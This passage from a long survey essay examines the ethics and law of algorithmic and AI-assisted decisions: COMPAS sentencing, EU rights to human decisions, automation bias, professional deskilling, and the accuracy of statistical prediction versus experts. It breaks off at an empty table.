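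Loomis's case is also a hard one for the test. A judge who reads a horoscope and ignores it has not sentenced anyone for a bad reason. If the COMPAS score made no difference to the sentence, Loomis's complaint is nearly as weak as a complaint about the horoscope. But a judge can't easily tell what he would have decided without a score he has already seen. Loomis had good reason to doubt the judge's assurance that the score made no difference, particularly because the judge gave it after Loomis had challenged the sentence.

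The test works like a side constraint, because no saving makes a system permissible if some of its subjects could not reasonably endorse it. But savings still affect what is reasonable. If a claimant's demand for a two-day hearing over a small payment would make others wait for months, her objection to a quicker method may be unreasonable. Two people can therefore agree on the test and still disagree about how much efficiency should count.

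In *Algorithm Evaluation Without Autonomy*, Hill doubts that the argument needs autonomy. He imagines an AI that will torture and kill the last surviving humans if they ever all agree on a moral principle. Nobody could then reasonably want everyone to endorse any principle, but it would still be permissible to hug a friend. The example is far-fetched, and Hill grants that the test may work well enough for real algorithms. His more important objection is that the four considerations can explain what is wrong with an algorithm without appealing to autonomy. A consequentialist, who judges actions only by their results, will also object to unreliable scores that ruin careers.

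Hill is right about the software in these cases, but the agreement might not hold if the software were better. Suppose Houston dismissed 100 teachers a year on secret scores, 95 of them rightly, and students learned much more as a result. If SAS would have withdrawn the program rather than reveal its formula, a consequentialist might accept that the five wrongly dismissed teachers could not check their scores. Those five could still complain that the district had ended their careers without giving them any way to show that it was wrong. Their complaint is easier to explain by what the district owes each of them as a person than by the total of good and bad results.

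### Power over people who have not been harmed

In *Freedom, Agency, and Information Technology* (2021), Rubel and colleagues also argue that a person is free only if she has an adequate degree of autonomy and nobody dominates her. To dominate someone is to have arbitrary power to interfere with her choices. In their example, a woman may vote only with her husband's permission. He gives it, so nobody interferes with her, but she is not free, because he could have refused. This idea of domination comes from republican political theory, especially the work of Philip Pettit.

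A Houston teacher with excellent scores was in a similar position. The district had not harmed her, but next year's score might end her career, and she would have had no real way to contest it. If freedom requires the absence of domination, she was already less free than a teacher in a district that let teachers check their results. More accurate scores would have made her job safer, but on this view she would still have been less free.

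Rubel, Castro and Pham call a loss of freedom bad on the face of it, but accept that other values, such as public health, can outweigh it. The priority of freedom is then a presumption, and it applies to human officials as well as software. A caseworker who can refuse a benefit on a whim, with no appeal, dominates claimants more than a program with public rules whose mistakes a tribunal can correct. The argument from domination therefore supports a right to see the reasons for a decision and to challenge it, but does not show that a person must make the decision.

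### Who bears the weight of a decision

Susienka argues in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026) that handing sentencing over to a program would fail to respect the defendant, even if the program was unbiased, always recommended the sentence that the best judges would choose, and let anyone inspect its reasoning.

Susienka starts from recognition respect, Stephen Darwall's 1977 term for the respect people owe each other simply as persons. It differs from the esteem people earn by being honest or talented. A murderer may have forfeited most people's esteem, but his judge still owes him recognition respect. Susienka thinks that when a decision will change someone's life, such respect requires more than a correct result. It also requires that a person who understands what the decision means for the one affected make it, accept it as their own and tell them. She calls this "bearing the moral weight"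 and thinks it matters most for people such as judges and doctors, whose roles already give them duties to the person concerned.

In Susienka's view, software cannot bear the weight of sending someone to prison, because it has no self-consciousness or emotions and does not share the vulnerability that lets people feel compassion for each other. An official who merely passes on its output does not bear that weight either, so the defendant goes to prison without anyone having faced what that will mean for him. Her objection holds even if the software makes no mistakes, whereas philosophers who write about responsibility for AI mostly worry that nobody will answer for the mistakes it does make.

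She also thinks that people diminish themselves when they hand over such decisions. A judge who has to pass each sentence herself repeatedly faces the question of whether the law is just, which she could avoid if she only forwarded a recommendation. Following the American philosopher John Dewey, Susienka says that citizens, too, lose their sense of "effective responsibility" for their society when they stop taking part in its decisions. Like Mill's argument about practice, this second argument depends partly on how people actually respond to automation.

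Part of Susienka's case rests on too sharp a contrast between statistics and attention to individuals, as when she writes that "probability tells us nothing about any individual case". A doctor who prescribes a drug because it helps nine in ten patients with the same condition is properly using facts about a group to treat one person. A judge's hunch that a defendant will reoffend also comes from experience with other defendants. A better reason for wanting a person to look at the case is that people may notice something no questionnaire covers, for instance that the defendant has just become his younger sister's only carer.

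Kant held that nothing with a price can make up for violating dignity. Susienka also appeals to dignity but does not draw his strict conclusion. She allows that AI may sometimes be the best option all things considered, perhaps when people would otherwise wait too long for a decision. She wants a right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases and leaves public debate to determine which.

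Her argument also allows for software that advises. A judge who reads the recommendation, studies the case, agrees, and explains the sentence to the defendant in her own words seems as responsible for it as a judge who worked alone.

### Hurried officials and willing subjects

"A Right to a Human Decision" (2020), by the American legal scholar Aziz Huq, mostly argues against a general right of this kind, although Susienka counts Huq among the advocates of a right to a human decision. Huq finds that a general right is not justified by accuracy, by people's interest in taking part and hearing reasons, by the need for individual treatment, or by harm to others. He thinks people would usually do better with a right to a "well-calibrated" machine decision, one that meets proper standards of accuracy and fairness.

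Huq's proposal suits people who mainly want the right result. It would have helped the Houston teachers, who needed correct scores more than they needed a human evaluator. But better calibration can't provide recognition respect, so if people are owed that too, his proposal is incomplete. Susienka needs to show that human decisions do provide it.

Many officials probably don't, since one who decides 60 files in an eight-hour day has eight minutes for each and may never meet any of the applicants. Susienka can reply that such an official is failing in a duty that a program cannot have. That is a good reason to give officials fewer cases, but if an office can't afford to, a right to a human decision would give the applicant only an official's signature and a longer wait.

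The same problem arises when a person reviews a decision made by software. Susienka expects reviewers to overrule the software rarely. She quotes a Council of Europe study in which Karen Yeung warns that reviewers may become "moral crumple zones", people who take the blame for a system they only partly control. The rate of disagreement alone doesn't show whether this has happened. Wisconsin's corrections department predicted that its staff would disagree with COMPAS in about 10% of cases, but a careful reviewer of a much better program might disagree in only 1%. Better evidence is whether reviewers have time to read the file, whether they can change the result, and what happens to them if they do.

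Some people would rather have a machine judge them. Susienka mentions people who have suffered from biased officials, and she does not want to deny them an AI judge. If the judge owes the defendant recognition respect, the defendant can plausibly waive it, much as consent lifts a side constraint. But her second argument is about what judges and citizens lose, and the defendant's consent doesn't restore that. The victim may also want a person to hear the case.

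When these interests conflict, the defendant's should usually count for more than the judge's. A judge's need to exercise responsibility is a poor reason to make a man face someone he has cause to fear. The victim's claim is stronger than the judge's, because the sentence also responds to what happened to her. The defendant may be wrong to expect fairer treatment from software, as the dispute over COMPAS shows. His preference should count only if he has a real alternative. If a benefits office offers a program's answer today or a person's in six months, a claimant who needs to pay her rent will choose the program even if she would rather be heard by a person.

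### The right in European law

European Union law comes closer than American law to a general right to a human decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. This covers an automated loan refusal but normally not a film recommendation.

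The rule has three exceptions. An organisation may automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still give their point of view, contest the decision and demand that a human intervene. A law that authorises automation must include suitable safeguards.

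The consent exception is compatible with a side constraint, but the other two make the rule more like a presumption. A parliament can authorise automation to save public money, provided it adds safeguards. The contract exception covers only "necessary" automation, a word that European data protection authorities read narrowly. But their guidance gives the example of an employer who receives tens of thousands of applications for one job and may need software to sift out the irrelevant ones. Efficiency can therefore defeat the presumption if there are enough cases to decide.

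The right to human intervention after a decision is firmer. A company that relies on contract or consent to automate a decision cannot refuse human review just because it is expensive. This resembles the constraint in the imaginary benefits office, "Never refuse a hearing to a claimant who asks for one", although Article 22 sets no standard for how much time or attention the reviewer must give.

The word "solely" could have let a company escape the rule by having an employee sign whatever the software recommended. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. She asked how SCHUFA had calculated it and received only a general outline, because the agency treated the details as a trade secret. SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision. The court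 held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, and in this case a poor score led to refusal almost every time. The court also described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so a company must comply even if nobody complains.

On this reasoning, Houston's scores might well have counted as decisions, because the district defined an ineffective teacher by her score. Loomis's score probably would not have, if the judge gave it as little weight as he said. (Criminal sentencing falls under a separate EU directive with a similar rule.) The ruling is vague about cases between these two. A lender who departs from the score in 30% of cases could argue that it does not draw strongly on the score. The court ruled more firmly on secrecy in February 2025, after a phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit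 check. It held that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how such a system used their data. A company that pleads trade secrecy must show the information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, treats credit scoring, hiring, assistance to judges and decisions about public benefits as high-risk uses of AI, with some exceptions. Makers of systems for these uses must design them so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, override their output or stop them, and stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong. Organisations that use the systems must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

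For engineers, the Act's oversight rules resemble Feenberg's safety code for boilers. They may look for the cheapest design, but only among those that a person can oversee. The Act offers less to the person whom the system judges. She can ask for an explanation of the system's part in a decision that harmed her, but the Act gives her no right to have a human make the decision. A bank could satisfy the oversight rules with a trained employee who can overrule the program but hardly ever does. Under the Act's preamble, a human must make the final decision in court, but a preamble only guides interpretation and is not binding.

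The AI Act goes further in one area, crime prediction. Since February 2025 it has banned software that predicts whether a person will commit a crime solely from a profile or a personality assessment. The police cannot avoid the ban by showing that such predictions would save time or by obtaining the person's consent, so it is the clearest constraint in either law. The ban does not cover software that supports a human assessment based on verifiable facts linked to a crime.

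Legislators have been revising both laws, largely to reduce costs. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a package that it said would save €5 billion by 2029 (Rijo, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*, 2026). The Council, which represents the member states' governments, gave final approval to the changes to the AI Act in June 2026 (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The oversight rules had been due to apply from August 2026, but the Commission had proposed postponing them for uses such as credit scoring and hiring until December 2027 at the latest. Under that timetable, a bank does not yet have to comply in December 2026.

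The changes to the GDPR are not yet law, so Article 22 still applies in its original form. On 21 October the governments agreed their position, as the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reported that negotiations between the EU institutions would follow. In mid-November the German news site netzpolitik.org's topic page *Digitaler Omnibus* still described the changes as planned.

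The Commission's proposal would turn Article 22 from a right not to face automated decisions into a list of conditions under which organisations may make them. It would also let a company treat automation as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the decision. A bank with enough staff to assess every loan application could then much more easily defend using software alone. Applicants could still ask for human intervention, but only after they had been refused and had decided that the refusal was worth contesting.

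## People who decide with AI advice: skill and values, 2019–2026

The European rules on human oversight rely on people such as a bank employee who has the final say on every loan and can overrule a credit-scoring program. But that power is of little use to her or the applicants if she can't tell when the program is wrong, or has forgotten how to assess a loan without it.

Buijsman and colleagues argue that AI advice can reduce a person's autonomy even when she still makes every decision herself. They focus on domain-specific autonomy, the capacity to govern oneself within one area of skill, such as reading scans or assessing loans. A radiologist could lose much of her autonomy at work without losing any at home. Autonomy within a domain requires both competence and values of one's own.

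They accept that some losses of skill do no harm. A programmer who relies on a coding assistant may become worse at writing code by herself, but if she writes better programs with it than she did alone, she has gained more than she lost. Many people have become worse at mental arithmetic because they use calculators, and they rarely miss the skill.

This concession could undo much of their argument. A doctor also has a larger aim, her patients' health, and if software helps her achieve it, her fading skill at diagnosis might seem as harmless as the programmer's fading skill at coding. Buijsman and colleagues answer that losing control over one's decisions and values is much more serious than losing the ability to code, but they mostly assert this without arguing for it. Their remarks on calculators suggest a better answer. Calculators are very reliable, and their serious failures are easy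 to spot, so nobody needs to be good at arithmetic to supervise one. But a doctor who has to catch the software's mistakes still needs her skill at diagnosis, which the software lets her stop using.

### When nothing signals a failure

Buijsman and colleagues say that most AI systems, unlike many other tools, give their users no sign that something is wrong. A worker can see that a shovel is cracked before she digs with it. An MRI machine is far more complicated, but radiologists learn how it fails. They pause the scan if a patient breathes at the wrong moment, because they know the image will be inaccurate. By contrast, a program that relies too much on colour may label another bright yellow object as a banana, and the label looks just like a correct one. The program's confidence rating is a poor guide, because a tiny change to an image can produce a badly wrong answer with a high rating.

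Suppose a program is right in 95 cases out of 100. A user who knows only this figure can't tell which five answers to reject. She can check everything, which may take as long as working alone, or accept everything and pass on five mistakes. People usually deal with such problems through metacognition, the ability to monitor their own thinking. Doubt makes them slow down and look again. If nothing seems unusual, they feel no doubt and can't tell whether they are still getting closer to their goal.

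Automation bias is older than AI. *The Tools of Their Tools*, a review in The New Atlantis of Nicholas Carr's *The Glass Cage*, describes how the cruise ship Royal Majesty ran aground on a sandbar in 1995. Its satellite navigation antenna had failed, and for more than 30 hours the crew trusted a false position on their screen despite clear signs that something was wrong. Carr distinguishes automation bias from complacency, in which people stop paying attention, and thinks both get worse as a system becomes more reliable.

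Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second International AI Safety Report, describe a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions, some of them wrong. Participants corrected fewer mistakes when a correction took extra effort. People who thought well of AI also corrected fewer, but this is only a correlation because the experiment could not randomise attitudes. The effect of effort suggests that missing warnings are only part of the problem, since people may also leave a mistake because it is tiresome to fix. Labelling data is a low-stakes job, and Bengio and colleagues add that automation bias varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. The experiment therefore can't show how often a doctor would let a mistake through.

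### Skills that fade or never form

Mill thought that mental powers improve only with use. The best recent test of what happens when professionals stop using them comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Some doctors use software that marks suspicious spots on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without the software in the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of these examinations before the introduction (226 of 795) and 22.4% after it (145 of 648). At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more patients in the later period.

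The fall of six percentage points is about a fifth of the original rate, but the true fall could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 points. The study did not randomly assign patients to the two periods, so the later patients may have had fewer adenomas. The link with the software remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. The reviewers found no other direct evidence of clinical deskilling.

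How much the doctors gained in exchange is also uncertain. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (2026) reports that randomised trials had led people to expect the software to raise detection, but that more recent studies of everyday practice cast doubt on this. If the software adds little, the doctors have lost skill without the benefit that makes the programmer's loss harmless.

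Much of the other evidence is self-reported. Buijsman and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which financial professionals reported that as they relied more on AI, they knew less about their customers and about how to do their work unaided. They also cite research from 2011 and 2014 in which doctors became less confident in their own diagnoses. Bengio and colleagues report a study of 666 people in which heavier users of AI tools scored lower on a questionnaire about their own critical thinking. None of these results measures performance. The questionnaire also can't show whether AI use lowered the scores, since people who dislike hard thinking may use AI more.

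Confidence and skill can change independently. A doctor who has seen a program catch something she missed may become less sure of herself without becoming less skilled, and her new modesty may be justified. The Polish doctors could have lost skill without losing confidence, because a doctor who overlooks an adenoma usually doesn't find out. But Buijsman and colleagues are right that a loss of confidence can do harm by itself. Someone who no longer trusts her own judgment will hesitate to overrule a program even when she has noticed its mistake.

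Beginners may never acquire the skill. In a 2024 study by Darvishi and colleagues, students reviewed each other's work with prompts from an AI tool. After the researchers removed the tool, the students' comments were shorter and more generic, and more of them needed revision. The students had evidently come to depend on the prompts. This doesn't show that they had lost an ability, because they may never have had it and the researchers did not follow them for long.

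AI may also help some beginners learn. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, studied six doctors after their training and reported better results in later colonoscopies among those who had trained with detection software. Six people are too few for a firm conclusion, and the doctors might have differed in other ways. But the result is plausible, since software that marks a growth on the screen shows a trainee what to look for. Carr makes a similar point about early spell checkers, which highlighted a possible error and left the writer to fix it, so she learned something each time, whereas autocorrect fixes the word before she notices. But the students' tool also only gave prompts, so leaving the work to the learner does not guarantee that she will manage without help later.

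### Values that shift unnoticed

Good advice should be able to change a person's mind, so the difficulty is to say when it changes too much. Kempt, Colombo and Nagel (2024), in *Human-Machine Relations and Relational Autonomy*, use an example from decision theory that helps. A woman is choosing health insurance for the next ten years. She rates each possible outcome and thinks she has a 20% chance of health problems:

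| | Health problems (20%) | No health problems (80%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premium plan | 6 | 3 | 3.6 |
| Basic plan | 4 | 5 | 4.8 |
| No insurance | 0 | 10 | 8.0 |

On these figures, she goes without insurance. If a program then shows her that the real chance of health problems is 60%, the expected values become 4.8, 4.4 and 4.0, and she buys the premium plan. The program has corrected her estimate of the risk, but she is still using her own ratings.

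Suppose instead that the program keeps describing uninsured people as irresponsible, and that without noticing, she comes to rate being healthy and uninsured at 5 instead of 10. No insurance is then worth 4.0, so she buys the basic plan, although she has learned nothing new about her health. Kempt and colleagues consider help with such a table to support autonomy if the result represents her own values better. In practice the two kinds of change are hard to separate, because a vivid description of an illness may both inform and frighten her.

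Buijsman and colleagues worry most about changes of the second kind. Jakesch and colleagues (2023) had 1,506 people write posts about whether social media is good for society. Some had help from a language model that the researchers had biased for or against social media. These people more often wrote posts that agreed with the model, and their answers to a later survey leaned the same way. Only 10% of them noticed the bias when it matched their existing opinion, and 30% when it contradicted their opinion.

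Vicente and Matute (2023) asked participants to classify images in a medical task, and gave some participants advice from a system that made a systematic mistake. Those who received the advice copied the mistake and kept making it in a second task without the system.

These experiments are good evidence that advice can still influence people afterwards without their noticing, but they don't show that anyone's values changed. They found changes in opinions about social media, which aren't deep commitments, and a habit of misreading images, which is an error rather than a value. Both research teams also tested people soon after the advice. Buijsman and colleagues infer that many small shifts will add up over months or years, which is possible, but the shifts could also fade or cancel out.

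Their test for an authentic change is whether the person could in principle become aware of it, because otherwise she can't judge whether it fits who she is. Most of Jakesch's participants did not notice the model's bias, but someone could have told them about it afterwards, so their new opinions might still count as authentic. A stricter test that required people to notice each influence would disqualify most of what anyone believes. For example, a young doctor picks up attitudes from senior colleagues without noticing, and few people would say that her professional values are not her own.

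A widely used program differs from a senior colleague mainly in how many people it influences. It can push thousands of people in the same direction, while a colleague may influence a dozen trainees, who will also meet colleagues with other views. Buijsman and colleagues cite research finding that ChatGPT tends to align with American norms and opinions, so they think users elsewhere are at greater risk of absorbing values that don't fit their own.

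### Redesigning the work

Buijsman and colleagues mainly propose changing what professionals do alongside AI, rather than having them stop using it. At present, people often have to correct a system that is doing the same task as they are, and they are bad at this. Drivers who trust a self-driving car more take longer to react when they have to take over. In a 2023 study by the Boston Consulting Group, consultants who used a language model did 23% worse on a problem-solving task than those who worked without it. The researchers had picked a problem that the model was likely to get wrong, so the figure reflects how poorly people correct a faulty answer, not the model's average effect on their work.

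People stay more alert if they do the whole task themselves. Researchers found that drivers who used assistance systems that only press gently against the pedal and steering wheel did not react more slowly. In a Swedish study of breast cancer screening, Dembrower and colleagues (2023) compared the usual two radiologists with one radiologist and an AI system working independently. Among about 55,000 women, the radiologist and the AI system together found 261 cancers and the two radiologists found 250.

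This arrangement takes no extra time and nearly halves the number of readings radiologists do. The researchers counted the cancers found but did not measure changes in the radiologists' skill. Buijsman and colleagues infer that the radiologist keeps her skill because she still reads each scan without seeing the system's answer. That inference seems right for her, but a hospital that needs half as many readings will eventually employ fewer radiologists or give each one less practice.

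When people have to check a system's advice, designers can warn them that it may not apply. One kind of warning flags a case that looks unlike the data the system learned from. Another gives a reason for a different conclusion. For example, NarxCare, an American program, scores the risk that a patient who asks for opioid painkillers is addicted. It searches her record of past purchases, which can include drugs she bought for a sick pet. A notice that a vet wrote some of the prescriptions would give the doctor a reason to doubt the score.

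Buijsman and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has properly tested such warnings. They cite evaluations from 2021 to 2024 of a related remedy, software that explains its answers. In these, the common kinds of explanation did not help people reject wrong answers or accept right ones more often. Warnings also take time. If a program reads 200 scans a day and flags 20, a radiologist who spends five minutes on each flagged scan loses an hour and 40 minutes. If the program turns out to be wrong about only one of the 20, she may soon stop looking carefully.

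The philosopher Sass replied to Buijsman and colleagues that professionals should learn digital literacy, in particular how to interpret a program's estimates of its own uncertainty. In a companion paper, *The Role of Digital Literacy in Maintaining Autonomy in AI Decision-Support* (2025), Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez agree that this would help but think Sass expects too much of users and too little of designers. A driver may know that her car can fail and still be unable to watch the road for hours with nothing to do. An employer who rewards quick decisions will also discourage people from acting on what they have learned. The paper cites a 2025 study by Kosmyna and colleagues in which students who wrote with a language model made far less mental effort than students who wrote unaided. People making so little effort may not respond to a warning even if they understand it.

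The companion paper suggests using uncertainty as a filter, so that the system decides the cases where its uncertainty is low and people see only the doubtful ones. This saves a great deal of time and gives people work that holds their attention, but it also hands most of the decisions to the system. If a program decides 900 of 1,000 cases and gets 98% of them right, 18 people get a wrong decision that nobody has looked at. Beginners may also need to learn from easy cases before they can manage hard ones.

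A third remedy is regular practice without the tool, which pilots and doctors already accept in other forms. Bengio and colleagues mention "reliance drills", in which an organisation tests whether its employees depend too much on AI. Buijsman and colleagues know of no results showing that special training helps people notice when an AI system has failed.

Practising without AI can harm patients as well as take up professionals' time. Suppose a clinic performs 1,000 colonoscopies a year, and detection software finds adenomas in three more patients per 100. If the doctors do 100 examinations without the software to stay in practice, they miss adenomas in about three patients that the software would have found. Suppose also that the software is out of order for 20 examinations a year, and that practice preserves the six percentage points in detection that the Polish doctors lost. Practice then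 prevents about one miss during those examinations. On these figures, practising on patients does more harm than good, unless it also helps the doctors notice what the software overlooks the rest of the time. Practising on recorded examinations would avoid this harm and take up only some of the doctors' working hours.

The last remedy is deliberate friction, a step that slows people down to make them think. A program might prompt a doctor to write down her own diagnosis before it shows its answer. If this takes 30 seconds per patient and she sees 40 patients a day, she loses 20 minutes. Bengio and colleagues report research in which slow, deliberate thinking counteracted common mental shortcuts, such as clinging to the first suggestion. Buijsman and colleagues hope that friction will also make people aware of changes in their values, but say this needs more research.

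The experiment with 2,784 people suggests that it matters which choice a program makes more laborious. Many programs let a user accept a recommendation with one click but require a written explanation to reject it. Since people correct fewer mistakes when correcting takes effort, this design probably increases automation bias. Asking for a reason in both cases would be slower but fairer to the user's own judgment.

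Some people seem to like being challenged. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) measured the values of 121 people, showed them three AI advisers discussing everyday dilemmas, and asked which they would consult. Participants most often chose the adviser that argued from their own values for the decision those values seemed to count against, which got 40% of the choices. Such an adviser might tell a person who cares most about her family that taking a promotion would help her support them. An adviser that shared both their values and their likely decision got 31%, and one that reached their likely decision for other reasons got 29%.

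This is a promising form of friction because it makes a person think again without imposing values she doesn't hold. But Park and colleagues measured which adviser people chose, not whether they thought harder or decided better. The preference for the challenging adviser also disappeared when participants chose advisers for new tasks. Many participants did not want AI to act for them. They turned down every adviser in 12% of cases when they would only consult one, and in 38% of the same situations when it would act on their behalf.

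Buijsman and colleagues also propose systems that adapt to each user's values, rather than requiring users to adapt to the system's. This would protect people from assumptions they don't share, but it could also confirm their prejudices. If a hiring manager prefers applicants from her own university, the system would rank those applicants higher.

### What AI advice should leave to people

In *AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy*, Laitinen and Sahlgren (2021) think that current AI programs have no duty to respect anyone, because they are not moral agents. They argue that an AI system still ought not to obstruct human autonomy, in the same sense that a clock ought to show the time and is defective if it doesn't. The duty to ensure this belongs to the system's designers, sellers and users, and to legislators.

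On this view, a diagnostic program that lulls doctors into agreement is defective even if nobody intended it and every doctor is content. Laitinen and Sahlgren call willingly deferring to someone else instead of forming one's own judgment "cognitive heteronomy", and they think systems should discourage it. They also accept that delegation can be autonomous. Whether it harms a person in the long run depends on how far the loss of ability spreads and how badly she might need to manage alone. This supports the distinction between the programmer and the doctor. Laitinen and Sahlgren don't say how much efficiency a designer should give up, because they treat respect for autonomy only as a strong presumption.

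In *Authenticity in algorithm-aided decision-making*, Karlan describes a problem that can arise even if a person keeps her skills and values. For example, a hiring manager named Hallie uses a program to reduce over 250 applications to 15, interviews six people, and hires someone who does the job well. She is sincerely committed to treating all applicants fairly, but filters of this kind often disadvantage minority applicants. If hers did, she has acted against her values without knowing it. Karlan thinks this is most likely when the decision is complex, the program's workings are hidden, and the user knows little about such programs and relies on the program a lot but not entirely.

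Karlan recommends avoiding opaque programs where possible, preferring simple models that people can read, and teaching users how opaque programs tend to go wrong. If Hallie had seen a fairness audit, she could have used the filter more cautiously or not at all. Karlan contrasts the filter with a human assistant who, when Hallie asks, says he is looking for the "right kind of people", so she can reject his selection. This contrast is too favourable to people, since a biased assistant may hide his reasons or not know them. A program is also easier to test than a person, because testers can give it 1,000 identical CVs under different names if its maker allows this.

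Kempt and colleagues start from relational autonomy and think that machines can add to the support people get from each other. Their example is a pregnant woman in a very conservative community who is inclined to have an abortion but can't discuss it with her family or most of her friends. Because her relationships restrict her autonomy, a chatbot could increase it by giving her information, helping her plan her finances and letting her consider what she herself wants.

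They nevertheless conclude that "we should not automate our relations". They argue that a machine matches a user to patterns in its data and does not judge her character as a friend would. It also has no interests of its own, and nobody can blame it for bad advice. The first reason depends on the technology and becomes weaker as software learns more about each user. The point about blame is more durable. A junior doctor who asks a senior colleague about a scan gets an opinion from someone who is accountable for it and may also have noticed that she rushes when she is tired. If she asks a program instead, she may get a better answer about the scan, but over the years she could lose the colleague who would have told her about the rushing. A hospital can partly prevent this by using the time the software saves for doctors to discuss cases with each other.

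### Whether professional discretion matters in itself

A hospital that pays for warnings, practice and slower decisions needs to know whom these measures are for. Laitinen and Sahlgren hold that autonomy is valuable both in itself and as part of well-being and dignity. This is as true for doctors as for anyone else. But autonomy means governing one's own life, and a doctor who decides how to treat a patient is exercising authority over someone else, so her own right to autonomy can't justify that authority.

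Karlan's cases suggest that a professional's freedom to act on her values matters mainly when those values are good and acting on them doesn't harm others. In one variation, Hallie doesn't care about fairness and is happy with an assistant who picks what she considers the right kind of people. Her decision matches her values perfectly, but Karlan finds nothing good in it. He also says that if an algorithm keeps a car from hitting a pedestrian, saving the pedestrian outweighs any concern about the driver's authentic choice.

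Discretion is easier to defend as a safeguard for the people whom the professional serves. Doctors who prescribe more opioids than NarxCare advises risk being labelled overprescribers, losing their licences or even being prosecuted. A doctor who knows that her patient bought the painkillers for a dog can in theory overrule its score, but doing so could end her career. The patient then suffers because the doctor isn't free to use her judgment. The remedy is to let doctors depart from the score if they record a reason, which other doctors then review. Complete discretion would be a poor safeguard, because some doctors prescribe opioids carelessly.

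As a safeguard, discretion should give way wherever something else protects people better, but professionals also have two claims to it for their own sake. The first is about their working lives. Someone who spends 40 hours a week monitoring a computer for mistakes has a duller job than someone who reads scans herself. If two arrangements are equally good for patients, as the two ways of reading mammograms roughly were, the radiologists' interest in using their skill is a good reason to choose the one they prefer. That interest may even justify some extra cost to the employer, as decent working conditions generally do, but it doesn't justify worse care.

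The second claim is about conscience. Suppose a program recommends refusing a benefit, and the caseworker who has to sign the refusal is convinced it would be cruel. Making her sign would interfere with her moral autonomy, even if the program were right. She can fairly ask not to sign, much as Kant's pastor may resign. But she isn't entitled to grant the benefit on her own authority, so the office would have to find someone else to decide.

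The safeguard argument also has to include future patients. Even if software serves today's patients best, patients in ten years will need doctors who can notice when it has gone wrong and teach others to do the same. This is a reason to preserve skills that seem unnecessary now. But if doctors keep in practice by examining some patients without the best available tool, those patients face extra risk for the sake of other people's safety, and the hospital should ask them first.

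## When the machine decides better: the argument from accuracy, 1954–2026

A patient who agrees to be examined without the best software accepts the extra risk herself. Most patients never get that choice, because the doctor decides whether to use the software and whether to follow it. When a doctor keeps that discretion, her patients bear any added risk. Suppose a program misses 5 cancers in 100 and a doctor misses 10. If the doctor sees 1,000 patients with cancer over her career and always trusts her own judgment, she will miss about 50 more cancers than if she had followed the program.

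This suggests that people who decide for others have a duty to defer to the method that does those others the least harm, unless they have a good reason not to. If a machine makes fewer serious mistakes, a judge or doctor who overrules it because she would rather decide for herself is putting her own interest first. Mill would have little ground to object, because he defended only the risks people take with their own lives.

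The argument depends on evidence that machines do make fewer mistakes. Psychologists began collecting it long before anyone had a useful AI system.

### Formulas against experts

In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared experts' predictions with those of simple formulas. In all but one, the formula did at least as well as the experts. For example, counsellors at the University of Minnesota predicted new students' grades after interviewing them and reading their test results. A clerk predicted the same grades from only two numbers, the student's rank in high school and score on an aptitude test. The clerk did about as well as the counsellors for women and somewhat better for men.

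Meehl knew that a formula can miss something obvious. Suppose it gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema on Friday, but he has just broken his leg. Anyone who knows about the leg should ignore the formula. Meehl and others later argued that experts make such exceptions too often, for facts that seem important but hardly change the odds, and so lose more accuracy than they gain.

Grove and colleagues (2000) reviewed 136 such studies from medicine and psychology. The formula was clearly better in 63, the experts were better in 8, and the other 65 were roughly ties. On average the formulas were about 10% more accurate, a modest lead. The experts did relatively worse when they had interviewed the person. This finding counts against defending hearings in a benefits office as a way to avoid mistakes. But a hearing can also correct a false entry in a claimant's file, and studies of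 prediction rarely test that.

The best-known modern study is *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), by the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and a team that included several economists. They used records of more than 750,000 defendants in New York City to test whether a program could improve on judges' bail decisions. The law required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would fail to return to court, so the program predicted that risk.

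The comparison was difficult because nobody knows what a jailed defendant would have done if released. But cases reach judges more or less by chance, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. The researchers started with the defendants whom lenient judges had released, had the program choose more of them to jail until it was jailing as many as a stricter judge, and compared the results. By their estimate, the program could have cut missed court dates by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people with no rise in missed dates. Judges had released nearly half of the 1% of defendants the program rated riskiest, and 56% of those released did not come back to court.

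These gains depend on judges following the program's recommendations. Kentucky required its judges to consult a risk score in 2011, but the legal scholar Megan Stevenson found that releases rose only slightly and that judges gradually returned to their old habits. A defender of the duty to defer would blame the judges for this.

A common compromise is to let the machine advise and a person decide. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) analysed 106 experiments on such combinations. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better by itself. Two of the experiments show why:

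| Share of correct answers | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
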